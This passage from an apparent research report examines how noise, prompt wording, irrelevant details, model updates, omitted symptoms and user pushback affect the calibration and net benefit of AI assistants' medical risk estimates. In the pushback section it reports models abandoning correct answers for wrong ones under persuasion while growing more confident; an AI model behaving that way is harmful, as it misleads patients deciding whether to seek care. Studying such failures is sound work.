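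Engineers can remove this variation by forcing the additions into a fixed order, but this slows the software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. SGLang also lets users fix the seed, the starting number for the random choices, so that answers are repeatable even above temperature zero.

Repeatable answers would help researchers check each other's work, but they wouldn't make the assistant's risk estimates more accurate. Fixing the random seed makes every repeat return the same draw, which may have been a poor one. Two people with the same symptoms would still get different answers if they described those symptoms differently. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, adds that the settings that give the most consistent answers may be the least like ordinary use.

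### How noise lowers the calibration slope

Suppose an assistant is perfectly calibrated apart from chance. Each patient has an underlying log-odds *L*, which is correct, and each run adds independent noise *e* with an average of zero:

stated log-odds = *L* + *e*

Researchers take one answer per patient and fit Cox's regression. Since the true log-odds are *L*, the slope is roughly what they would get by regressing *L* on *L* + *e*:

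slope ≈ covariance of *L* and *L* + *e* / variance of *L* + *e*

The noise is unrelated to *L*, so the covariance is just the variance of *L*, and

slope ≈ variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance between runs)

If the variance between patients is 1 and the variance between runs is 0.25, the slope is about 1/1.25 = 0.8. This approximation treats the logistic curve as a straight line. When the average risk is near 50%, the exact slope is about 0.77.

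A variance of 0.25 means a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. For a patient whose real risk is 10%, typical answers would range from about 6% to 16%. The test makes the assistant look overconfident even though these answers have no systematic error. The people who hear the highest numbers include some whose risk is high and others whose run happened to come out high, so their average risk is lower than the numbers they hear. Similarly, the average risk of the people who hear the lowest numbers is higher than those numbers.

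Noise can also make an assistant look as if it overestimates risk. For a patient with a real risk of 2%, a run that is 0.5 too high in log-odds gives 3.3%, and one that is 0.5 too low gives 1.2%. The first error is larger in percentage points, so when risks are low, noise of this size raises the average stated risk by about 13% in relative terms.

The noise is hard to detect from the AUC. For a rare event with normally distributed log-odds, it lowers the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.74. Lin describes a related rule from psychological testing, that the correlation between a measure and anything else can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. In this example the reliability is 0.8, so noise multiplies the correlation between stated and true log-odds by √0.8, or 0.89, and multiplies the slope by the full 0.8.

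### Single answers and averaged answers

Researchers often run each question several times and average the results. If they average the log-odds from *k* runs, the variance of the noise falls to 1/*k* of its original value.

| Runs averaged | Variance of the noise | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.98 |

All four slopes describe the same assistant. A researcher who averaged five runs could fairly report that the averaged answers were almost perfectly calibrated. But the person with chest pain asks only once, so the slope for the answer they see is 0.80.

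The same mismatch also distorts recalibration. If a hospital derives its correction from five-run averages but applies it to single answers, the corrected answers still have a slope of only 0.84. Deriving the correction from single answers and applying it to averages gives a slope of 1.19, which means the corrected probabilities are not extreme enough.

A study with one run per patient measures the right thing for a user who asks once, provided the noise is independent from patient to patient. But it can't show why the slope is low. An assistant that consistently exaggerates every log-odds by a quarter also has a slope of 0.8, and averaging its answers wouldn't correct that.

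Repeated runs can separate the two causes. Let *b* be the slope that the assistant would have if researchers could average away all the noise. Then

observed slope ≈ *b* × repeatability

where repeatability is the share of the variance that comes from differences between patients. If *b* is 1.25 and the repeatability is 0.8, the observed slope is 1, so noise can also hide underconfidence. With GPT-5.5's repeatability of 0.968 in the study by Ay and colleagues, noise would lower a perfect slope only to about 0.97. It therefore explains very little of the slope of 0.81 on day 1, though sampling error could explain the rest.

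Repeatability can change sharply with the quality of the input. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on transcripts of 111 people in Scotland talking about their daily lives. Each model estimated every person's score on a questionnaire for anxiety and depression three times. Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B had repeatabilities of 0.89 to 0.96, whether a human or a speech recogniser had written the transcript. Llama-3.1-8B's repeatability was about 0.8 on the human transcripts but fell to 0.36 for anxiety and 0.38 for depression when about 10% of the words were wrong. The models estimated questionnaire scores rather than risks, but a risk estimate that varied as much would have a calibration slope below 0.4, even if its average over many runs were perfectly calibrated.

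The slope also depends on how much the patients differ in risk. Suppose a hospital uses the assistant only for patients a nurse has already judged to be at moderate risk, and the variance between them is 0.25 instead of 1. With the same noise as before, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.5, although the assistant has not changed.

### Opposite advice for identical patients

Random answers are easier to handle with net benefit. Researchers can calculate it for each run and take the average, which is the net benefit a group of people should expect if each person asks once. But this average can hide how arbitrary the individual decisions are.

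Suppose 1,000 patients are identical in every relevant way and each has a real risk of 18%. The assistant's answers average 18%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs, and each patient acts if the answer is 20% or more. That threshold is half a standard deviation above the average, so if the answers are normally distributed, about 31% of runs reach it. About 309 patients therefore act and 691 don't. Two patients chosen at random have a 43% chance of getting opposite advice.

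Measured by decision curve analysis, the harm is very small. Each patient who acts has an expected gain of 0.18 − 0.82 × 1/4 = −0.025, so the net benefit for the whole group is 0.309 × −0.025 = −0.008, compared with 0 if nobody acts. The loss is small because a risk of 18% is close to the threshold, where acting and not acting are almost equally good. For patients with a real risk of 12%, the expected loss from mistakenly acting is four times as large, but only about 2% of runs would lead them to act. If everyone's real risk were exactly 20%, net benefit would be the same whether the assistant sent all of them to hospital, none, or a random half.

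This is a reasonable result for a hospital that cares about total outcomes. Patients might disagree, since a third of them have a procedure that the others avoid, and the difference has nothing to do with their health. People at home can also raise their own chance of acting without meaning to. Someone who asks three times and acts on the most alarming answer would act in 67% of cases. Averaging five runs would reduce the share who act to 13%, but only if the product does the averaging or the person knows to do it.

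### One set of patients, four prompts

Changing a prompt's wording can change the numbers much more than chance does. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, Kuo, Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT 18 facts about each of 435 intensive care patients in Taiwan who had bleeding in the brain. Of these patients, 86 (19.7%) died in hospital. The researchers used GPT-5.3 Instant through the ordinary web page in March 2026. They tried four prompts: a plain request, a request with example patients, a request to reason step by step, and a request with both the examples and the reasoning. They compared ChatGPT with a boosted decision tree model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals.

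The paper reports sensitivity and specificity at a cut-off of 50%, which is enough to calculate net benefit at that threshold. For the plain prompt, the sensitivity was 0.965 and the specificity 0.560, so the net benefit is

0.965 × 0.198 − 0.440 × 0.802 × 1 = −0.16

The table gives the results for all four prompts and the trained model. The two middle columns are also calculated from the published figures.

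| Prompt | AUC | Patients given a risk of 50% or more | Share of these who died | Net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.874 | 54% | 35% | −0.16 |
| Examples | 0.861 | 69% | 28% | −0.30 |
| Examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 44% | 40% | −0.09 |
| Reasoning | 0.868 | 46% | 39% | −0.10 |
| Trained model | 0.913 | 15% | 75% | 0.08 |

The four prompts had almost the same AUC, but the share of patients at or above the 50% threshold ranged from 44% to 69%. Reporting only discrimination would hide this difference. With every prompt, a doctor who acted when the reported risk was at least 50% would have done worse than one who acted on no one, whose net benefit is 0. The reported risks were too high, and overestimates do harm when the threshold is well above the death rate, as it was here.

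A correction fitted separately for each prompt would remove most of the difference between them. Kuo and colleagues also found that the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the prompt. If a doctor with a threshold of 20% flagged the patients above those cut-offs, the net benefit would be about 0.10 for all four prompts, though this is slightly optimistic because the cut-offs came from the same patients. The trained model's own balanced cut-off would give 0.13, and flagging everyone would give roughly 0. So the assistant's ranking was useful in all four cases, but the meaning of its numbers changed with the prompt, and nobody has fitted a correction for the prompt that a person writes at home.

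Several features of the study make it weak evidence about the effect of wording alone. The prompts asked for the "relative" likelihood of death, which an assistant could reasonably take as a request for a ranking score. Kuo and colleagues did no calibration analysis and warn against treating their results as direct evidence of miscalibration. They ran each prompt only once, so some of the difference between prompts could be due to chance. The example patients had all died, which probably raised the estimates for reasons that have little to do with phrasing.

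The researchers also pasted all 435 patients into one conversation for each prompt, so the assistant's number for one patient could depend on the others. Suppose that in one run it settles on a scale that is too high for everyone. In log-odds, each answer is then

*L* + *c* + *e*

where *c* is the same for all the patients in that run. A shared shift leaves the AUC and the slope alone and changes calibration-in-the-large. The similar AUCs and very different shares above 50% are roughly what such shifts would produce. The 435 answers would contain a great deal of information about the ranking but only one draw of *c* for each prompt.

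When users write their own prompts, this shared shift becomes noise. Suppose the variance is 1 between patients, 0.05 between runs of the same prompt and 0.25 between people's wordings. A study with one fixed prompt would find a slope of 1/1.05, or about 0.95. If every patient described the symptoms in their own words, the variances would add up and the slope would be 1/1.30, or about 0.77. High repeatability under one fixed prompt is therefore poor evidence that the answers will be steady in ordinary use.

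### Facts that shouldn't matter

People who describe their own symptoms also include details that don't affect their risk, and a formula has no input for these. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 patients with 15 clinically relevant features each, such as a diagnosis and a depression score. They then added up to 50 irrelevant features, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, five at a time. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each patient's risk of being admitted to hospital. The researchers used a neutral prompt, a logical one, one that emphasised human impact and one that asked for clinical judgement. They ran every combination five times, for 44,000 answers in total.

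Panda and colleagues measured instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average score with the added irrelevant facts and the average without them. For GPT-4o mini, instability rose with the number of irrelevant facts under every prompt. The rise was less consistent for the other models. At the strict significance level the researchers chose to allow for multiple tests, it was significant in 8 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt. Their conclusion that irrelevant facts destabilised all the models under all the prompts is therefore too strong. Averaged over the models, instability was greatest with the logical prompt and smallest with the clinical one.

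They also found that the first five irrelevant facts caused the largest jump. Some of that jump would appear even if the facts had no effect, because two averages of five runs differ by chance, and absolute differences can't be negative, so they don't cancel out. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about half the standard deviation of single runs. A second set of five runs with no added facts would have shown how much of the jump was noise. The results for GPT-4o mini are more convincing, because noise of constant size can't explain a steady rise as more facts are added.

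The models' explanations are harder to dismiss, though they may not reflect what drove the scores. One answer added 0.5 to the risk because the patient had a driving licence, and another subtracted 0.5 because the patient was bilingual. The size and even the direction of such adjustments varied from patient to patient. If irrelevant facts only add noise, they lower the calibration slope in the same way as random variation. But if people in one social group mention certain facts more often, those facts could shift that group's estimated risks up or down, and the average over all patients might not show it.

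The invented patients have no outcomes, so the audit can't show which scores were right or provide a calibration slope or decision curve. The prompts also told the models to leave out baseline risk, so the scores weren't ordinary probabilities of admission.

### When the assistant places the order itself

In the cases so far, a person has read the number and decided what to do. Some language models now work as agents and carry out a task step by step in a computer system. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested agents that could order tests, prescribe drugs and refer patients in a simulated hospital record system. They ran each of 50 tasks from an existing benchmark five times with identical input, using two small open models at two temperatures. The table covers the tasks in which the agent placed an order in at least one run.

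| Model and temperature | Tasks with an order | Orders differed between runs | Ordered on some runs only | Different clinical content | Pairs of runs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 28 | 78% |

Different clinical content means the agent ordered a different test or drug, or entered a different dose or measured value. In 22 of the 43 tasks in the last row, the benchmark gave all five runs the same verdict, nearly always "fail", although the orders differed. The agents passed 18% to 31% of runs, and no agent passed all five runs of a task while changing what it ordered. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in inconsistent ways. Bellibatlu and colleagues write that a frontier model might show none of this inconsistency.

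Their method is useful for any model. A decision curve assumes that a prediction above the threshold leads to the action, but an agent's action can vary between runs, so researchers have to record it each time. In each of three tasks, Qwen placed a referral on four of five runs and lost it on the other by writing a faulty request. If the referral was needed, averaging over the runs counts as 0.8 of a true positive, although a real patient would either have been referred or not.

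Bellibatlu and colleagues also warn against comparing studies by the share of cases in which the answer ever changed, because that share grows with the number of runs. In the 18% example, a patient would get conflicting advice in 84% of sets of five runs and 97% of sets of ten. The chance that two runs disagree is 43% regardless of the number of runs, so they recommend reporting how often pairs of runs disagree.

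### Clinical prediction models vary too

A defender of assistants could reply that medicine has never had the fixed predictor that the tests require. The HEART score, for example, includes a doctor's impression of the patient's history. Two doctors may score that history differently, and a single point can move a patient's total from 3 to 4 and the published risk from 1.7% to 12%. This noise lowers the calibration slope in the same way as noise in an assistant's answers. The two specialists in the study by Ay and colleagues also differed clearly in how often they gave false reassurance.

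Prediction models also vary with the particular patients in their development data, because other patients from the same population would have produced a different formula. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated this by developing 1,000 models in the same way, each on a new sample of 100 patients. When they applied all 1,000 to one person whose real risk was about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%.

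Researchers with only one dataset can imitate this by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from the data, allowing repeats, until they have a new sample of the original size, then rebuild the model on that sample. They do this at least 200 times. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used this method on models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. When the data covered 40,830 patients, the alternative models would have given a person with a predicted risk of 20% a risk between 15% and 25%. With 500 patients, the range was from about 0% to 80%. Yet the AUCs of the models built on 500 patients nearly all fell between 0.77 and 0.82, so, as with the four ChatGPT prompts, discrimination stayed stable even though the predicted risks did not.

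The reply is right that clinicians already rely on numbers that could easily have been different. Judged by how much their numbers could vary, a formula built on 500 patients may be more arbitrary than GPT-5.5 under a fixed prompt. But the two kinds of variation affect a validation study differently, because the alternative formulas are hypothetical and the study tests the one that the hospital will use, whereas an assistant's answers keep varying after the study has ended.

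Researchers can measure the noise in an assistant's answers by repeating the question, and reduce it by averaging. Repetition doesn't help with a badly overfitted risk formula, which gives a patient the same wrong number every time. Developers can average over several formulas, but only before the model goes into use. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared several approaches on simulated data and three medical datasets. Averaging over models refitted to bootstrap samples gave the most stable risk estimates for individuals, with an AUC similar to that of a single model.

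### Borrowing the stability checks

Riley and Collins distinguish four levels of stability: the average predicted risk, the spread of predicted risks, the predictions for subgroups, and the predictions for each individual. The same levels apply to an assistant if repeated runs and different prompt wordings take the place of refitted models. In Taiwan, the prompts clearly changed the spread of the numbers and almost certainly their average, although the quality of the ranking stayed about the same.

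Their plots carry over with little change:

- A prediction instability plot would show all of a patient's answers against that patient's average answer, so that readers could see where on the scale the assistant is least steady.
- Calibration curves, with one curve for each run or wording, would show whether a good result depended on a lucky choice of prompt.
- Decision curves drawn in the same way would show the thresholds at which the assistant beats both defaults under every wording, and those at which it does so only under some.

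They also define a classification instability index, the share of refitted models that put a patient on the opposite side of the threshold from the original model. An assistant has no original answer to compare against, so the chance that two runs disagree is a more natural measure. In the 18% example, that chance is 43%.

Riley and Collins do not call the range of predictions from refitted models a confidence interval, and the range of an assistant's repeated answers should not be called one either. An assistant may answer 16%, 18% and 19% when the real risk is 40%. GPT-5's estimates for the patients in Kumamoto were steady but much too low.

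How stable predictions need to be depends on their purpose. In an example from Riley and colleagues, prescribing statins to everyone with a predicted risk above 10% may reduce heart disease across a country even if many individual predictions are unstable, and net benefit is the right measure of that. Variation in a predicted risk between 30% and 100% may not matter either if every reasonable threshold is below 10%. But Riley and colleagues argue that most consultations aim to help the individual patient. For someone with chest pain and a threshold of 1%, an assistant that answers 0.5% on one run and 2% on the next gives opposite advice, although the answers differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

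## What happens when the model is updated and the user shapes the conversation?

A validation study's results may not hold after the model is updated, even if the study averaged over runs and wordings, because every answer came from the old version. The results also apply in practice only if the model receives information in the same form as in the test and people act once the stated risk passes their threshold. Clinical prediction models don't fully meet these conditions either, and statisticians have learned to handle some of the resulting problems.

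### Versions without a name

When a company updates an assistant, the assistant's web page may not give a version number for researchers to cite. Developers who use the company's programming interface (API) can often request a dated version, but some model names in the API refer to different versions over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

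The same paper describes work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version twice and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, which helps separate the effect of an update from ordinary variation between runs. Neither study measured calibration.

The 200-question benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues provides the clearest comparison of calibration, as it included three successive versions of two Claude models. The last column shows how much better each version's Brier score was than the score it would have received by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

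| Version | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | −3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 32% |

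Confidence became more informative with each version, although the calibration error rose between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. The amount of reasoning may matter too. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at the standard setting, but the low-effort score varied enough between runs that this gap is only suggestive.

An update can fix calibration on one task and leave it poor on another. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), models had to match anonymous writing samples to their authors. GPT-4o averaged 86% confidence with 25% accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two years later, averaged 64% confidence with 63% accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol also declined to answer in 15 sessions, which GPT-4o never did. But GPT-5.6 Sol was still clearly overconfident in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, the audit of AI agents described earlier. Not every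 new model improves. DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy in one condition of the writing test and was among the most confident models in every condition.

An update that improves calibration can do harm if a hospital keeps its old correction. The assistant in the 10%/90% example had a slope of 0.5, so the hospital halves the log-odds of every probability it reports. Suppose an update makes the assistant perfectly calibrated, so that it reports 25% and 75% for the same two groups. The old correction turns these into 37% and 63%, which gives a slope of 2. A doctor with a threshold of 30% would now treat everyone, and net benefit would fall from 0.321 to 0.286.

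### How clinical models go out of date

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no number of studies can establish once and for all that a clinical prediction model is valid. Patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure the same things differently, and both patients and measurements change over time. A validation study therefore shows how well a model performed in one place and period.

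One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers followed it through 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but deaths had fallen to 2.8%. Patients had become older, which raised their scores, while better anaesthesia and care may have made surgeons more willing to operate on them. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have missed the growing overprediction.

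Models of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, developed with data from 2003, also increasingly overestimated risk by 2012, although their AUCs had stayed at about 0.75. Calibration can vary just as much between places. A model of death from COVID-19 had an average calibration slope of 0.50 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, and the slope expected in a new group ranged from 0.34 to 0.66.

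In all these examples the formula stayed the same while patients and their care changed. An assistant faces those changes too, but its model also changes. When calibration drifts gradually, a hospital has time to notice that predictions are becoming too high, but a model update can change calibration overnight.

The clinical remedy is to monitor a model's performance and update it when calibration deteriorates. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) similarly advises business researchers who label text with language models to fix the version where they can, keep a set of test items with known properties, and rerun that set whenever the provider, version or settings change. If reliability drops much, they should return to the old version. For long projects, the paper suggests extra periodic checks, such as every quarter.

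A hospital could test a new version of the model on the records of former patients. Since it already knows their outcomes, the test could take a day, with no need to wait and see which new patients have heart attacks. This works for a fixed prompt that contains a complete record, but less well for conversations, because a patient's second message may answer a question that only the old version asked. People using the model at home also usually can't go back to an earlier version.

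### What patients leave out

The HEART score requires a value for each of its five items, but someone describing chest pain to an assistant decides what to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people supply the information. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about medical problems, including a bleed around the brain and a blood clot in the lung. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home.

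When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

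The transcripts suggest that part of the loss occurred before the assistant gave its advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In 7 of those, the person mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Two people described symptoms of the bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

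Simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. The simulated patients also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

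The models date from 2024, and the participants read about symptoms rather than experiencing them. Newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues caution that gains on medical exams may not carry over to conversations with real people. The study didn't collect probabilities from the assistants, so it can't provide a calibration slope.

Details that users leave out could affect an assistant's calibration. Suppose 1,000 people have chest pain, and in half of them it spreads to the arm. Of those with spreading pain, 20% have a heart problem, compared with 5% of the others. An assistant that is told whether the pain spreads reports a risk of 20% or 5% and is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose 200 of the 500 people with spreading pain don't mention it, and the assistant treats an unmentioned symptom as absent.

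| Stated risk | People | Heart problems | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 65 | 9.3% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The slope falls from 1 to 0.57, although the model hasn't changed. At a threshold of 8%, net benefit falls from 0.065 to 0.039, which is lower than the 0.049 from sending everyone to hospital.

The assistant could restore its calibration by saying 9.3% to everyone who doesn't mention their arm, since that is the average risk among people who send such messages. But it would then give the same figure to 200 high-risk people and 500 low-risk ones, whom it could tell apart by asking about the arm.

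### When better information makes calibration worse

The information entered into clinical models also differs between testing and use. The Wells score for blood clots in the lung includes a judgement about whether another diagnosis is less likely. Van Calster and colleagues report that agreement between doctors on the whole score was moderate at best, with kappas of 0.38 and 0.47. In a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on which clinician examined them. Clinicians who recorded high rates said they asked about it more thoroughly, and clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

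More careful measurement can make a model's predictions worse if its developers used less carefully measured data. Suppose the chest-pain assistant's developers correct 5% to 9.3% to allow for omissions, and a later version asks everyone about their arm. People whose pain doesn't spread have a real risk of 5%, but the assistant still tells them 9.3% because of the correction.

This experience is most useful for assistants that ask every patient the same questions, and less so for free conversation, because fixed questions let researchers define each input and check how reliably people answer. Tests that use hospital records are particularly weak evidence about people at home. In the study by Ay and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.5 worked from data that an intensive care unit had collected.

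An assistant should also become more confident as relevant information accumulates. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested this with 583 cases, giving models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all the information about each patient. They compared 27 ways of measuring confidence, and none was reliable across all three sets of cases. Some methods based on stated confidence did well on doctor–patient dialogues, but on cases adapted from medical exams they did much worse than methods based on token probabilities or agreement.

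Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, retrieves the typical symptoms of the suspected disease, has the model mark each as present, missing or contradicted by what the patient said, and combines the marks into a confidence score. An unmentioned symptom can therefore lower the score. With Llama 3.1 on one set of dialogues, MedConf's AUC was 0.129 higher than the average of the other methods. However, they evaluated confidence only by how well it ranked answers and how closely it correlated with accuracy, so the results provide little information about calibration.

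### When the user disagrees

A person who hopes to avoid hospital may reply that their symptoms are surely just indigestion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested how such pushback affects calibration. They asked three small open models factual questions and then sent a message to persuade the model to change its answer. The table shows the expected calibration error of stated confidence before and after that message.

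| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% → 42% | 15% → 32% | 42% → 51% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% → 58% | 20% → 35% | 34% → 46% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26% → 31% | 15% → 20% | 48% → 47% |

The error rose in eight of the nine cases. Zhang and colleagues used token probabilities to examine Llama more closely. Llama switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and it became more overconfident. Among the conversations in which its confidence rose, 23.7% involved a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. A correction fitted to first answers would therefore be unsuitable for answers given after an argument.

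Zhang and colleagues reduced the error after pushback to below 10% in every case by training a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations. A hospital could do this with an open model but generally not with a company's assistant. Frontier models may not react to pushback as strongly as these small ones.

Larger models show a related pattern. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer raised the models' confidence in it, which made them reluctant to change it. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. The same assistant could therefore hold to its answer too firmly when a patient adds a new symptom and give it up too easily when a patient simply objects.

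Neutral follow-up questions seem to matter less. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three frontier models to elaborate on their answers over five turns. Average stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and changed by less than one point for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study included only 15 conversations per model.

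The study also reports large changes in calibration error, but these are hard to believe. In a control condition, Gemini answered each question repeatedly in fresh conversations, and its error apparently fell from 0.327 to 0.005. A model with no memory of its earlier attempts can't learn from them, so the drop probably comes from how the study calculated or scored the results. A third of the questions also had no single correct answer.

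### How people read an assistant's confidence

Decision curve analysis assumes that people understand the stated probability and compare it with their threshold. In the study by Bean and colleagues, much of the loss occurred after the assistant gave its advice, because participants often left out relevant conditions it had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

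Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people judge an assistant's answers from its wording. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from token probabilities.

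| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

These readers saw the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the explanation's length and its stated certainty ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). Readers trusted "sure" answers most and "not sure" answers least. But they also trusted longer explanations more, even though length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of certainty.

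Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of wording that always reflected the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings from cases where the two matched. Readers' calibration and discrimination improved. The accuracy of their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not, because people who doubted the model rarely knew the right answer. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

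Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the person has something better to do than follow it. People with chest pain have a better alternative than the experiment's participants did, because they can go to hospital without knowing any cardiology. The experiment therefore probably understates how much an honest "I'm not sure" could help them. It used older models and exam or trivia questions, so it is only indirect evidence about medical advice.

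Net benefit can fall a lot when people misread a model's confidence, even though the model's calibration slope stays the same. The 25%/75% assistant has a slope of 1, an AUC of 0.75 (about the same as the models in the table), and a net benefit of 0.25 at a threshold of 50%. Suppose 32% of people in each group misread its answer and do the opposite of what it implies. The AUC of their readings is then 0.59, and the net benefit falls to 0.09. If half of them misread it, the net benefit is 0.

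If everyone ignores the assistant, its advice adds nothing, but a decision curve computed from its stated probabilities would still show a net benefit of 0.25.

### Advice that changes what it predicts

If people follow an assistant's advice, their actions can change the outcomes that researchers use to test the assistant. For example, if it predicts a heart attack within 30 days, treatment may prevent one. This problem doesn't arise when the assistant diagnoses pain that the person already has, because a trip to hospital may reveal that the pain comes from the heart but doesn't change its cause.

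Suppose an assistant correctly tells one group that their risk is 30% without treatment and another that theirs is 3%. The first group goes to hospital, where treatment halves their risk to 15%, and the second stays at home. The calibration slope is now 0.66, below the ideal of 1, so the assistant looks overconfident because treatment lowered the first group's risk. If its developers recalibrate it on these outcomes, it will tell the next high-risk group that their risk is 15%. People who go to hospital only when their risk is at least 20% will then stay at home, and their risk without treatment will be 30%.

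The opposite case is more dangerous, because harm can make a model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A hospital wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy, which has side effects, so it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy because they have the worst outlook, even though their tumours respond best to it.

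The table puts invented numbers on this example, with 100 patients in each group.

| Tumour | Predicted six-month survival | Survival when everyone had radiotherapy | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more in survival. The calibration slope rises from 1 to 2.2, which shows that something has changed. But a statistician who treats this as ordinary drift will update the model to predict 20% for fast-growing tumours. The new model will be perfectly calibrated, and the hospital will keep withholding radiotherapy from the patients who benefit most from it.

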